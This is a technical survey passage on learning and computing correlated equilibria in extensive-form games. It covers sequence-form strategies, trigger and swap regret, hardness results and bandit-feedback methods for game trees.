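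Last-iterate convergence to a CCE is no easier than to a Nash equilibrium. The players randomise independently in each round, and a CCE in which players randomise independently is a Nash equilibrium. So if the players' current strategies converged to the set of CCEs in every game, they would also converge to the set of Nash equilibria. Finding a Nash equilibrium can take uncoupled players nearly $m^2$ rounds in a two-player game, even at a fixed accuracy.

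## Which equilibria are within reach in games with several moves and hidden information?

In poker, bargaining and many auctions, a single round contains several moves, and the players do not see everything that has happened. These are extensive-form games, which can be drawn as trees. Each node belongs to a player or to chance, each branch is a move, and each leaf gives every player a payoff. An information set groups nodes that a player cannot tell apart, for example because they differ only in the opponent's cards, so the player must behave the same way at all of them. The results below assume perfect recall, which means that players never forget what they have seen or done.

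A player's complete plan names a move for each of its information sets. If we treat every plan as an action, the tree becomes an ordinary payoff table and all the earlier results apply, but the table can be very large. Suppose a player gets one of ten cards and then bets or folds. The player has ten two-way decisions, one for each card, which make $2^{10}=1{,}024$ plans but only 20 decision-action pairs. With 100 cards, there are about $10^{30}$ plans but only 200 pairs.

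The sequence form, which Farina, Celli and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium*, use throughout, describes a strategy with one number per pair. For information set $j$ and action $a$, the number $q(j,a)$ is the product of the probabilities of all the player's own moves up to and including $a$. A poker player who bets half the time, and calls a fifth of the time when the opponent then raises, has $q=0.5$ for the bet and $q=0.1$ for the call. The only constraints are that the numbers are not negative and that

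$$\sum_a q(j,a)=q(\text{the player's last move before } j),$$

where the right-hand side is 1 if the player has not moved yet. These constraints are linear, so the valid strategies form a polytope. A player's expected payoff is also linear in its own $q$, which would not be true if we described the strategy by the separate probabilities at each decision.

### What the referee reveals

A referee in a game tree can give advice all at once or one move at a time, so there are several versions of correlated equilibrium.

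In a normal-form CE, the referee draws a complete plan for every player and tells each player all of its own plan before the first move. The player may then switch to any other plan. This is the original definition of CE, with plans as the actions.

Von Stengel and Forges (2008), in *Extensive-form correlated equilibrium*, proposed a version in which the referee also draws all recommendations in advance but reveals each one only when the player reaches the information set where it applies. A player who disobeys gets no further advice. The relevant deviations are therefore trigger deviations, in which a player obeys until it receives a particular recommendation at a particular information set and then follows its own plan. A distribution is an extensive-form CE if no player can gain from a trigger deviation.

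Both concepts have coarse versions. In an extensive-form CCE, a player who reaches an information set decides whether to keep following recommendations before seeing the one for that set. In a normal-form CCE, the player decides before the game starts.

A linear CE protects against every deviation that is a linear function of the player's sequence-form strategy and always produces a valid strategy.

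A small signalling game, similar to one that von Stengel and Forges use, separates most of these concepts. An applicant is good or bad with equal probability, and only the applicant knows which. The applicant sends the employer a red or a blue letter, whose colour does not affect the payoffs. The applicant earns 1 if the employer hires and 0 otherwise. The employer gains 2 by hiring a good applicant, loses 3 by hiring a bad one, and gets 0 by rejecting. Without further information the employer should reject, because hiring loses 0.5 on average.

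No normal-form CE improves on this. An applicant who knows the whole plan, a colour for each type, can work out each colour's chance of success. The applicant will obey only if the plan assigns both types a colour with the highest chance. Good and bad applicants therefore have the same chance $p$ of getting the job, and the employer earns $\frac12(2p-3p)=-p/2$. Since always rejecting earns 0, $p$ must be 0.

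If the referee reveals moves one at a time, some hiring becomes possible. The referee tosses a coin to pick a winning colour and tells the employer to hire only on that colour. The referee tells a good applicant the winning colour, and tells a bad applicant a colour chosen by a separate coin toss. A bad applicant has no reason to disobey, because that colour carries no information about the winning one. Two thirds of the letters in the winning colour come from good applicants, so the employer gains $\frac23\cdot2-\frac13\cdot3=\frac13$ per hire on average. Averaged over all rounds, the employer earns $1/4$. This is the most the employer can earn in any extensive-form CE, because a bad applicant who picks a colour at random succeeds at least half as often as a good applicant can.

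The plan fails if the applicant hears both recommendations in advance. A bad applicant would copy the colour meant for a good one and always get the job. Copying is a linear deviation, since it replaces the two numbers for "bad" in the sequence form with the two for "good". In a linear CE, bad applicants must therefore do at least as well as good ones, and the employer again never hires.

A normal-form CCE even allows perfect screening. The referee tells good applicants the winning colour and bad applicants the losing one. Averaged over both types, the applicant succeeds half the time, the same as with any plan fixed in advance. A bad applicant would like to leave the scheme, but applicants must decide whether to join before they learn their type.

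| Equilibrium | When a player can choose to deviate | Employer's highest payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Normal-form CE | After hearing its whole plan | 0 |
| Linear CE | After hearing its whole plan, but only by a linear rule | 0 |
| Extensive-form CE | At a decision, after hearing the move | 1/4 |
| Extensive-form CCE | At a decision, before hearing the move | 1/4 |
| Normal-form CCE | Before the game starts | 1 |

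The two extensive-form concepts agree here because each player makes only one decision per round, with two actions. CE and CCE agreed in Chicken for the same reason.

### Splitting regret over the tree

Players can reach a normal-form CCE by keeping their external regret low. They can do this by running a small, separate learner at each information set, without listing their plans.

Let $b_j^t(a)$ be the probability with which the player chooses $a$ at $j$ in round $t$. Let $g^t(j,a)$ be the total payoff from the leaves where $a$ at $j$ is the player's last move, each weighted by the probability that chance and the opponents allow it. The player's own earlier probabilities do not enter. The value of an action and the value of a decision then follow from the bottom of the tree upwards:

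$$Q_j^t(a)=g^t(j,a)+\sum_{j'\text{ next after }(j,a)}V_{j'}^t,\qquad V_j^t=\sum_a b_j^t(a)\,Q_j^t(a).$$

The learner at $j$ treats $Q_j^t(a)$ as the payoff of action $a$. Now compare the player's actual strategies $q^t$ with a fixed plan $\pi$, writing $u^t$ for the player's expected payoff in round $t$:

$$\sum_t\big(u^t(\pi)-u^t(q^t)\big)=\sum_{j\text{ that }\pi\text{ allows}}\;\sum_t\big(Q_j^t(\pi(j))-V_j^t\big).$$

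Substituting the definition of $Q$ shows why. Each term adds the values $V$ of the next decisions, and the terms for those decisions subtract them. Only the values at the player's first decisions remain, and these account for what the player earned. The inner sum is at most the local learner's external regret, so total regret is at most the sum of the positive local regrets.

With ten cards, each decision affects at most a tenth of the expected payoff. Ten Hedge learners with two actions each therefore have a combined regret of at most $10\cdot\frac1{10}\sqrt{(T\ln2)/2}\approx0.59\sqrt T$. The bound for a single Hedge learner choosing among all 1,024 plans is $1.86\sqrt T$.

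This method is called counterfactual regret minimisation. Farina and colleagues describe it and its variants as the state of the art for finding equilibria of two-player zero-sum game trees. In a general-sum tree, low external regret guarantees only a normal-form CCE. The local learners guarantee more in the hiring game, where every decision is its player's first. A bad applicant with low local regret cannot keep doing worse than it would by always choosing the same colour, which rules out perfect screening. This protection is weaker at later decisions. Whether a player reaches a later decision depends on its own earlier moves, which may be correlated with the opponents' moves, but the local learner weights every round equally.

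### Learning an extensive-form CE

*No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (Celli and Farina, 2020) gave the first uncoupled learning rule that leads to extensive-form CE with any number of players. It defines trigger regret as the most a player could have gained from a trigger deviation. If every player's average trigger regret is small, the record of play is close to an extensive-form CE, by the same argument that links swap regret to CE.

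Farina and colleagues' version of the rule relies on trigger deviations being linear. Suppose a deviation is triggered by move $a$ at $j$ and then follows plan $\hat\pi$. It removes the weight $q(j,a)$ from that move and everything after it, and redistributes the same weight at $j$ and below according to $\hat\pi$. Each round has four steps.

1. The player keeps a transformation $\phi^t$, which is a weighted mixture of trigger deviations. For each trigger, one learner chooses how to continue, with its regret split over the tree as above. Another learner sets the weights on the triggers.
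2. The player finds a strategy that the transformation leaves unchanged, so that $\phi^t(q^t)=q^t$. It can do this from the top of the tree down, solving a small problem at each information set.
3. It draws a complete plan from $q^t$ and plays it.
4. It scores each trigger deviation $\phi$ by what $\phi(q^t)$ would have earned, and updates the learners.

The learners ensure that $\phi^t(q^t)$ earns nearly as much over time as $\phi(q^t)$ would have for any fixed $\phi$. The second step makes $\phi^t(q^t)$ the strategy the player actually used, so the player's trigger regret is low. Blum and Mansour's stationary distribution serves the same purpose for swap regret in games written as a payoff table.

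Each round takes time polynomial in the size of the tree. After $T$ rounds, the record of play is an extensive-form CE up to an error of order $1/\sqrt T$ with high probability. *Faster No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated and Coarse Correlated Equilibria* (2022) improves the error to order $T^{-3/4}$ in self-play. The scoring step, however, needs full-information feedback, including payoffs at decisions the player never reached.

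### Larger sets of deviations

Trigger deviations are linear, so a player who guards against all linear deviations also guards against trigger deviations. The general concept is a $\Phi$-equilibrium, a joint distribution from which no player gains by using any deviation in a given set $\Phi$. The same four steps work for any $\Phi$ if the player can learn over $\Phi$ and find a strategy that a given transformation leaves unchanged.

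Both are possible for linear deviations. In 2023, Gabriele Farina and Charilaos Pipis gave a polynomial-time learning rule for these deviations in game trees, and in 2025 they and three colleagues extended it to general convex strategy sets.

The effect of a nonlinear deviation can depend on which mixture of plans is behind a strategy, even when the mixtures have the same sequence form. *Swap Regret and Correlated Equilibria Beyond Normal-Form Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a square, whose centre is halfway between either pair of opposite corners. In the hiring game, an applicant who uses each colour half the time, whatever its type, may be mixing "always red" with "always blue", or mixing the two plans that give the types different colours. Both mixtures have the same sequence form. Suppose a bad applicant deviates by sending red if the colours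 recommended for the two types agree and blue if they differ. It then always sends red under the first mixture and always sends blue under the second. This deviation is quadratic because it involves products of entries in the sequence form.

One remedy is to let the player randomise over strategies and ask only that the transformation cause no change on average. Anagnostides and colleagues give a very short method for this. Start from any strategy $x_0$, apply $\phi$ repeatedly to get $x_1,x_2,\dots,x_M$, and draw one of $x_0,\dots,x_{M-1}$ at random. For any payoff function $u$ between 0 and 1, the average gain from applying $\phi$ is then

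$$\frac1M\sum_{i=0}^{M-1}\big(u(x_{i+1})-u(x_i)\big)=\frac{u(x_M)-u(x_0)}{M}\le\frac1M .$$

So $1/\varepsilon$ strategies are enough to keep the gain below $\varepsilon$. The remaining step is to learn over $\Phi$, which is practical if a moderate number of parameters describes every deviation in the set. In 2025, Brian Hu Zhang and colleagues gave efficient algorithms for such sets. When the sequence form has $d$ numbers, polynomials of degree $\ell$ need $d^{O(\ell)}$ parameters. The method therefore covers the quadratic deviation above, but takes much more computation as the degree grows. The set of all deviations, which defines normal-form CE, has no such short description.

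Arunachaleswaran and colleagues avoid the ambiguity in another way, for two-player games. They write each round's pair of mixed strategies as a product $x^t\otimes y^t$, average these products, and consider every way of splitting the average into a mixture of such pairs. A player's profile swap regret is what it could gain by best responding to the opponent's strategy in each pair, under the split that makes this gain smallest. An efficient algorithm can keep a player's total profile swap regret at order $\sqrt T$, although computing the regret of a given record of play is NP-hard. In a payoff table, such learners can reach exactly the outcomes that a referee could implement. They show that the two sets of outcomes can differ in polytope games, where players choose points from polytopes and payoffs are linear in each player's point.

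### Can players learn a normal-form CE?

TreeSwap, the method of Dagan and colleagues for very large action sets, also works when the actions are plans. When the player's decision tree has $d$ leaves, it reduces average swap regret to $\varepsilon$ within $d^{\tilde O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. This bound is polynomial in $d$ for fixed $\varepsilon$, but the exponent grows as $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

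In June 2024, Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games*, proved that no algorithm can be polynomial in both $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The theorem is now part of Anagnostides and colleagues' 2026 paper. For certain arbitrarily large trees, an adversary that fixes all payoffs in advance can prevent any learner from getting its expected swap regret below $\varepsilon$ for

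$$\exp\!\big(\Omega(\min\{d^{1/14},\,\varepsilon^{-1/6}\})\big)$$

rounds.

Dagan and colleagues had already built a hard adversary for payoff tables, one that rewards a single action in each round. This is harder to do in a tree, because payoffs are linear and plans that share many moves get similar rewards. The proof addresses this with random plans. The learner first picks one of $k$ branches, the environment then picks one of $n$ questions, and the learner answers yes or no. Within a branch, a plan is a list of $n$ answers, each written as $\pm1/\sqrt n$. A list has inner product 1 with itself, but two random lists agree on about half their answers, so their inner product is close to 0. An adversary can therefore reward agreement with one list and give the other random lists almost nothing, while keeping payoffs linear.

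The number of such lists can be huge. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that some pair among $N$ random lists has an inner product above $\delta$ in absolute value is at most $N^2e^{-n\delta^2/2}$. With 10,000 questions and $\delta=0.2$, this allows about $10^{43}$ lists. The learner cannot guess a list before the adversary first rewards it, so it does no better than it would in a payoff table with that many actions.

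The bound holds for learners with unlimited computing power and full information, so it also holds for bandit learners. It is informative only for very large trees. Ignoring the constant, even a tree with a million leaves gives $d^{1/14}\approx2.7$, which rules out success only within about the first 15 rounds.

The theorem of Anagnostides and colleagues covers one learner facing a fixed sequence of payoffs. It does not establish their conclusion that independent no-regret learning cannot reach correlated equilibria in polynomial time, because in self-play the payoffs come from other learners who follow the same rule. Nor could a count of rounds alone rule out success in self-play if the players see enough of one another's moves to communicate. They could use the opening rounds to share their payoffs, of which a game tree has only polynomially many, then all compute the same normal-form correlated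 equilibrium and cycle through its plans in the right proportions. This is closer to a prearranged code than to learning, and the computation might take exponential time, but it uses only polynomially many rounds. An obstacle to self-play would therefore have to come from computing time or from limits on what the learning rule may do.

### Is it hard to compute one?

If an efficient learning rule worked in self-play, one program could use it to compute an equilibrium by simulating all the players. But an efficient way to compute an equilibrium need not provide an efficient learning rule. Anagnostides, Golowich and colleagues (2026) note in *Fixed Sets and the Hardness of Computing Correlated Equilibria* that lower bounds for learning therefore do not rule out efficient computation by other means. For this reason, both of the group's 2026 papers also study computation directly.

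Anagnostides and colleagues start from an imitation game like Rubinstein's, where the player who chooses $x$ gets $-\|x-y\|^2$ and the player who chooses $y$ gets $-\|y-f(x)\|^2$, so $x=y=f(x)$ in a Nash equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a player who is told to play $x$ does best to play the average of the $y$'s that may be recommended with it, and a player who is told to play $y$ does best to play the average of the possible $f(x)$'s. Every recommended $x$ is therefore a weighted average of values of $f$ at recommended points. They call a finite set of points with this property a fixed set.

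Fixed sets can be much easier to find than fixed points. If $f$ turns a disc by a quarter turn, the corners of any centred square form a fixed set, although only the centre is a fixed point. To remove such easy answers, the proof slows the function down, replacing it with

$$f_\alpha(x)=(1-\alpha)x+\alpha f(x)$$

for a small $\alpha$. This has the same fixed points, but each step covers a distance of at most $\alpha$ in suitable units. If $k$ points form a cycle, they must then lie within $k\alpha$ of one another. The displacements $f(x)-x$ around the cycle add up to zero, and at neighbouring points they are nearly equal, so each is close to zero and every point is nearly fixed. A general fixed set need not be a cycle, and one value of $\alpha$ is not enough. The proof therefore uses many values at once, in separate blocks of coordinates, and shows that a fixed set with few points must reveal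 an approximate fixed point in some block. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument with several values, which the human researchers then simplified.

It follows that for every $C$ there is a $c$ such that finding a $d^{-c}$-CE that uses at most $d^C$ strategy profiles is PPAD-hard, even with two players whose payoffs are quadratic in their own strategies. The same holds for polytope games with a constant number of players, with $d$ replaced by the length of the game's description. For the polytope result, Anagnostides and colleagues assume the PCP for PPAD conjecture, because they are waiting for human experts to verify the proof that OpenAI announced. Without this assumption, they prove hardness only for exponentially small errors.

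The problem is hard only when the number of profiles is limited to fewer than about $1/\varepsilon$, because repeatedly applying $f$ yields an $\varepsilon$-approximate fixed set of about that size. Unless P = PPAD, the theorem rules out algorithms that run in time polynomial in $d$ and in the number of digits of accuracy, because they cannot output a long list of profiles in that time. It does not rule out algorithms that run in time polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$.

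It also does not cover game trees. The proof turns quadratic payoffs into linear ones by adding constraints to each player's strategy that approximate the squares. A polytope can include such constraints, but the sequence form of a tree has only the simple ones described at the start of this section. Anagnostides and colleagues list the complexity of normal-form CE in game trees as open.

*Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (Cheval, Horn and colleagues, November 2026) proves that finding an exact normal-form correlated equilibrium of a game tree, with any number of players, is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium of a payoff table. Only the first of the method's four steps may take more than polynomial time.

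1. Find an approximate Nash equilibrium of the tree, accurate to polynomially many digits.
2. Write each player's strategy as a mixture of a small number of plans. Since the players act independently, the result is also an approximate normal-form CE.
3. The players' plans may combine into exponentially many profiles. Find a distribution over at most $1+N(N-1)$ of them, where $N$ is the number of leaves, that leaves the gain from every deviation unchanged.
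4. Keep these profiles but choose new probabilities by linear programming, so that no deviation gains anything at all.

The last step checks exponentially many deviations with the same bottom-up recursion that splits regret over the tree. It always succeeds because, for a given list of profiles, the smallest achievable gain from deviating is either zero or larger than some tiny positive number. If the first step is accurate enough, the gain falls below that number, so zero must be achievable.

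Finding a good equilibrium is much harder. Cheval and colleagues cite a 2026 result that it is EXPTIME-hard to decide whether some normal-form CE gives the players a total payoff above a given threshold, so no polynomial-time algorithm can decide this.

They also prove a hardness result for trees when the number of profiles is limited. A public coin toss sends two players either to an arbitrary game with $r$ actions each or to a matching game where each picks one of $m$ labels and only one player wants the labels to agree. In any normal-form CE, the labels must be uniformly random even to a player who knows its whole plan, which requires at least $m^2$ profiles. If the limit is $(m+r-1)^2$, the players can barely correlate their actions in the other game, so their separate action frequencies there form an approximate Nash equilibrium. With $r=10$, the construction uses $m=8{,}192$, which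 makes the limit only 0.2% larger than $m^2$ and puts the players within about 0.033 of a Nash equilibrium. Finding a normal-form CE within this limit is therefore PPAD-complete.

These trees are hard only because the equilibrium has to fit into a short list of profiles. If the list can be longer, one can find a CE of the $r$-action game by linear programming and let the players choose their labels independently and uniformly. This takes at most $r^2m^2$ profiles, which is polynomial in the size of the tree. Cheval and colleagues leave open whether the general problem is PPAD-hard with a looser limit or none, and nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for it. The known algorithms for approximate equilibria run in polynomial time only when the accuracy is fixed, although Cheval and colleagues cite an efficient method for games with a shared state, a fixed number of players and a fixed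 number of steps.

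## How do players learn a sequential game from the hands they have played?

The learning rules for extensive-form CE described so far require a player to know, after every round, what it would have earned at decisions it never reached. A poker player who folds does not find out whether the opponent was bluffing. In a game tree, bandit feedback means that after each play of the game, a player sees only the information sets it passed through, its own actions there and its payoff. Below, a "hand" means one play of the whole tree, even if the game has no cards.

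Suppose a player has $X$ information sets with $A$ actions at each, and makes at most $H$ moves in a hand. Each move brings a payoff between 0 and 1, so the total payoff of a hand is at most $H$. Errors $\varepsilon$ are on this scale of 0 to $H$.

### Estimating losses along a path

Exp3 could treat every complete plan as an action, but the number of hands it needs would then grow with the number of plans, which is exponential in $X$. Since payoffs are linear in the sequence form, the player needs only one estimate for each pair of an information set $j$ and an action $a$. Let $\ell^t(j,a)$ be the average loss (1 minus the payoff) from taking $a$ at $j$, multiplied by the probability $p^t(j)$ that chance and the opponents allow play to reach $j$. If a hand passes through $(j,a)$ and the move pays $v$, the player sets

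$$\hat\ell^t(j,a)=\frac{1-v}{q^t(j,a)},$$

where $q^t(j,a)$ is the product of the player's own probabilities along the path. It sets the estimates for all pairs off the path to 0. The hand passes through $(j,a)$ with probability $p^t(j)\,q^t(j,a)$, so the factor $q^t(j,a)$ cancels and the estimate is correct on average. The player does not have to know $p^t(j)$.

The mean square of the estimate can be as large as $p^t(j)/q^t(j,a)$, and $q$ shrinks with every move. A player who tosses a coin at each decision has $q=1/2$ after one move and $q=1/1{,}024$ after ten. For a given ten-move path, most hands then give an estimate of 0, and a rare hand gives an estimate of up to 1,024. As with Exp3, one bad draw can mislead the player for a long time.

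In *Model-Free Learning for Two-Player Zero-Sum Partially Observable Markov Games*, Kozuno, Munos and colleagues (2021) used the same remedy as Exp3-IX and divided by $q^t(j,a)+\gamma$, which caps every estimate at $1/\gamma$. Their player updates its strategy only at the information sets it has just visited, so the computation per hand is proportional to $HA$ and the player can discover the tree as it plays. With high probability, its regret after $T$ hands against any opponent is of order $X\sqrt{AT}$, ignoring logarithms and powers of $H$.

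The factor $X$ comes from two errors, one that grows with $\gamma$ and one that shrinks. Adding $\gamma$ makes the player underestimate its own losses by up to $\gamma XAT$ in total. The estimates for a rival plan may also be too high by chance, by at most about $L/(2\gamma)$ for each pair the plan uses, where $L$ is a logarithmic factor. A plan may use $X$ pairs, so this second error is at most about $XL/(2\gamma)$ in total. The best choice of $\gamma$ makes the two errors equal, and their sum is then $X\sqrt{2LAT}$.

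### Balanced exploration

A fixed $\gamma$ does not adjust for the shape of the tree. Suppose a player first chooses Left, which leads to one further decision, or Right, after which chance picks one of nine further decisions. Each of these ten decisions has two actions. If the player chooses between Left and Right with a coin toss, it reaches the decision on the left in half of all hands and each decision on the right in one hand out of 18. If it chooses Right nine times out of ten, it reaches all ten equally often.

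Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Near-Optimal Learning of Extensive-Form Games with Imperfect Information*, build such a balanced strategy for each depth of the tree. It chooses moves in proportion to the number of decisions at that depth that they can lead to, and acts uniformly once it gets there. Let $q^*(j,a)$ be its sequence-form probabilities. Then any plan $\pi$ satisfies

$$\sum_{(j,a)\text{ at depth }h}\frac{\pi(j,a)}{q^*(j,a)}=X_hA,$$

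where $X_h$ is the number of information sets at depth $h$. In the example, a plan that goes Left uses one pair with $q^*=0.05$, which contributes 20. A plan that goes Right uses nine pairs with $q^*=0.45$, which also contribute 20 in total. With uniform exploration the totals would be 4 and 36.

The player now divides by $q^t(j,a)+\gamma q^*(j,a)$. The underestimation adds at most $\gamma HT$ to the regret, because at each depth $\sum q^*\ell^t$ is the expected loss of an actual strategy and cannot exceed 1. The overestimation adds at most $XAL/(2\gamma)$, by the identity above. The sum is now of order $\sqrt{HXAT}$, which is smaller than before by a factor of about $\sqrt X$. Bai and colleagues also have to rebalance the penalty that keeps the player's strategy from changing too fast, and their final regret bound is of order $\sqrt{H^3XAT}$.

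Their first method, Balanced OMD (online mirror descent), uses $q^*$ only in these calculations. Their second, Balanced CFR, is a version of counterfactual regret minimisation. The player follows the balanced strategy down to a chosen depth and its current strategy after that, playing one such hand for each depth before updating.

### How many hands a zero-sum game takes

Low-regret players must average their strategies in the sequence form to approach a Nash equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game tree. Suppose a player reaches a decision with probability 1 in one hand and always calls there, but in the next hand reaches it with probability 0.1 and never calls. The player's average strategy calls with probability $1/1.1\approx0.91$, not 0.5, because each hand is weighted by the player's probability of reaching the decision.

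The table gives the number of hands needed to learn an $\varepsilon$-Nash equilibrium, up to constants and logarithmic factors. The opponent has $Y$ information sets with $B$ actions each.

| Method | Hands | Must players know the shape of the tree? |
|---|---|---|
| Kozuno and colleagues | $H^2(X^2A+Y^2B)/\varepsilon^2$ | No |
| Balanced CFR | $H^4(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
| Balanced OMD | $H^3(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |
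| Adaptive FTRL | $H^2(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | No |
| Balanced FTRL | $H(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ | Yes |

*Adapting to game trees in zero-sum imperfect information games* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2022) introduced the last two methods. Adaptive FTRL uses the hands played to estimate how often each part of the tree comes up, so the player does not need to know the tree in advance. With 1,000 information sets per player, three actions at each and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the first bound is 600 million hands and the others are 600,000, if we ignore powers of $H$. However, the methods compared in the paper's experiments, including that of Kozuno and colleagues, performed about equally well. The gap between the bounds may therefore be due more to the proofs than to how the methods perform in ordinary play.

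In the worst case, any method needs at least order $(XA+YB)/\varepsilon^2$ hands, even if one program controls both players. The proof embeds a multi-armed bandit problem in the game tree. The player makes $H$ moves and receives a reward only at the end, so each of the $A^H$ paths acts as a separate arm. The number of information sets $X$ is of order $A^{H-1}$, so the number of arms is of order $XA$.

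If the number of actions may vary between information sets, the bound gains a factor of $H$. In one example, the player picks one of $K$ actions and then receives the same random payoff $H$ times. Finding a good action takes about $KH^2/\varepsilon^2$ hands, because the total payoff can be as large as $H$. The tree has about $KH$ actions in total, so this is $H$ times the number of actions, divided by $\varepsilon^2$. Balanced FTRL matches this bound up to logarithmic factors.

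All these bounds are for average strategies. Under the 2026 log-barrier method of Fiegel and colleagues, the current strategies converge. The method also extends to zero-sum game trees, using the same kind of path estimate.

### From two players to many

Balanced OMD keeps a player's regret low whatever the others do, so it also works in general-sum games with any number of players. If everyone uses it, the record of play is an $\varepsilon$-approximate normal-form CCE after about $H^3\max_i X_iA_i/\varepsilon^2$ hands. This number depends on the largest of the players' trees and grows only logarithmically with the number of players. Balanced CFR reaches the same kind of equilibrium, but the players must take turns exploring while the others hold their strategies fixed, which multiplies the number of hands by $nH$.

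The example of the employer who screened applicants perfectly showed that a normal-form CCE gives weak protection. *Sample-Efficient Learning of Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games* (Song, Mei and Bai, 2022) gave the first bandit method with a bound on the number of hands needed to learn an extensive-form CE. The method covers a family of concepts called $K$-EFCE, in which a player may disobey recommendations up to $K$ times and keeps hearing them until the $K$th time. With $K=0$ this is a normal-form CCE, and with $K=1$ it is an extensive-form CE. Larger values of $K$ are stricter, but even with no limit on $K$ the concept is weaker than a normal-form CE.

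For example, suppose player 1 can stay and earn 0.6, or enter and guess which side of a coin player 2 has secretly placed face up. A right guess earns 1 and a wrong guess earns 0. Player 2 earns nothing either way. The referee picks the side at random and tells player 1 to stay, but would name the correct side if player 1 entered anyway. This plan is an extensive-form CE, because a player who disobeys gets no more advice, so player 1 would earn 0.5 on average by entering and guessing. It is not a 2-EFCE, because a player still gets advice after disobeying once, so player 1 could enter, hear the correct side and earn 1.

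The players learn a $K$-EFCE by running a local learner at every information set. Each learner must have low regret under many weightings of the rounds at once, one for each list of earlier recommendations the player might have heard, whereas counterfactual regret minimisation weights all rounds equally. A round's weight is proportional to the probability that the player's strategy in that round would have produced the list. If the player has disobeyed fewer than $K$ recommendations on the way to the information set, the learner must have low swap regret under that weighting. After the $K$th disobedience, low external regret is enough. There are about $\binom HK A^K$ lists for each information set, so the method becomes more demanding as $K$ grows.

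With bandit feedback, each player in turn plays a batch of hands in which it uses balanced exploration at some steps and its current strategy at others. Everyone else holds still. Ignoring powers of $H$ and logarithms, the total is

$$\frac{n\,\binom HK^2\max_iX_iA_i^{K+1}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

hands, or $n\max_iX_iA_i^2/\varepsilon^2$ for an extensive-form CE. The dependence on $X$ is the best possible. But the players need a shared timetable, and the strategies they actually play while exploring carry no regret guarantee.

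### Hedge over deviations

Bai, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Phi-Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games via Online Mirror Descent*, remove the need for a timetable. They start by running Hedge over all trigger deviations and playing a strategy that the resulting mixture of deviations leaves unchanged. This rule looks impractical because each trigger deviation includes a complete plan for the rest of the tree, which makes the number of deviations exponential.

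Hedge needs only certain sums over these plans, and the sums factorise. If $L(j,a)$ is the accumulated loss of a pair, the total weight of all plans from $j$ onwards is

$$Z_j=\sum_a e^{-\eta L(j,a)}\prod_{j'\text{ next after }(j,a)}Z_{j'} .$$

If a player has ten possible cards and two actions for each, this replaces a sum over 1,024 plans with a product of ten two-term sums. The same recursion also works for trigger deviations, and each update takes time of order $X^2A^2$. The rule is equivalent to online mirror descent with a suitable penalty.

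For bandit feedback, the player uses capped path estimates. With a fixed $\gamma$, its trigger regret is at most of order $X\sqrt{AT}$, as in the zero-sum case. Balancing the recursion and the estimates reduces this to order $\sqrt{H^4XAT}$. The guarantee holds with high probability against any opponent, and each update needs only one hand. If all players have trees of the same size and use the rule, they reach an $\varepsilon$-approximate extensive-form CE in about $H^4XA/\varepsilon^2$ hands.

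This is fewer than Song and colleagues need by a factor of $nA$ (and some powers of $H$), but the two results define $\varepsilon$ differently. Trigger regret counts the gain from one trigger at a time, whereas Song and colleagues let a player combine triggers in separate parts of the tree. If a player could gain 0.01 on average from a deviation with each of ten cards, trigger regret would be 0.01 and their measure would be 0.1. The measures can differ by a factor of up to $XA$, so Song and colleagues' result could be the better one for someone who needs their stricter guarantee.

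The lower bound of order $XA/\varepsilon^2$ applies here too, so only the powers of $H$ and the logarithms can be improved. *Breaking the Square-Root Barrier for Linear Swap Regret in Polyhedral Games* (2026) describes self-play in which the error of an extensive-form CE falls much faster, like $\log T/T$, but the lower bound rules out this rate under bandit feedback.

### Branches that nobody visits

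All the methods above make players keep trying moves that look bad. A player who stops exploring a sequential game can get stuck in a way that cannot happen in one-shot games with visible actions. Even if the player sees every move and knows its own payoffs, it may be unable to work out what an alternative would have earned, because that can depend on how an opponent would have responded to a move that nobody made.

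In a self-confirming equilibrium, every player does the best it can given its beliefs, and nothing it observes contradicts those beliefs. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) traces the idea to Pierpaolo Battigalli in 1987 and, independently, to Drew Fudenberg and David Levine in 1993. Every Nash equilibrium is self-confirming, but a self-confirming equilibrium may not be Nash, because players may have wrong beliefs about branches that play never reaches.

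The following game adapts an example by Fudenberg and David Kreps. Two partners each earn 1 as long as both keep an agreement. If either breaks it, a judge awards 3 to one partner and 0 to the other without knowing who broke it. The judge earns nothing from either ruling. Suppose each partner believes the judge would favour the other. Both then keep the agreement, so no case reaches the judge and neither partner learns anything that contradicts its belief.

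This cannot happen in a Nash equilibrium. If the judge would favour the first partner with probability $p$, breaking the agreement earns the first partner $3p$ and the second $3(1-p)$. One of these is at least 1.5, so at least one partner should break the agreement. The partners' beliefs therefore cannot both be right, even if each is reasonable.

The example needs a third player. With two players, if each holds a single consistent belief, we can change each player's unobserved moves to match what the other believes. The result is a Nash equilibrium with the same play. With three players, two of them may hold incompatible beliefs about the third, and no single strategy for the third can match both.

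Keeping the agreement forever is not even a normal-form CCE, since one partner would gain at least 0.5 per hand by committing to break it. A partner with low regret therefore cannot keep it forever. Under the loss estimates above, the total estimated loss from keeping the agreement continues to grow while the total from breaking it stays the same, so the partner eventually tries breaking it and sees a ruling.

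Exploration is slow when a branch is hard to reach. *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (2026) studies how to infer players' preferences by offering them payments and watching how they respond. In its method for game trees, the length of each test grows like $1/\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is a lower bound on the probability of reaching the information set being tested. A decision that comes up in 1% of hands can take 10,000 times as many hands to test as one that always comes up. Better feedback would help more directly, because the partners could not keep their mistaken beliefs if the judge published a ruling in advance.

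### Poker with more than two players

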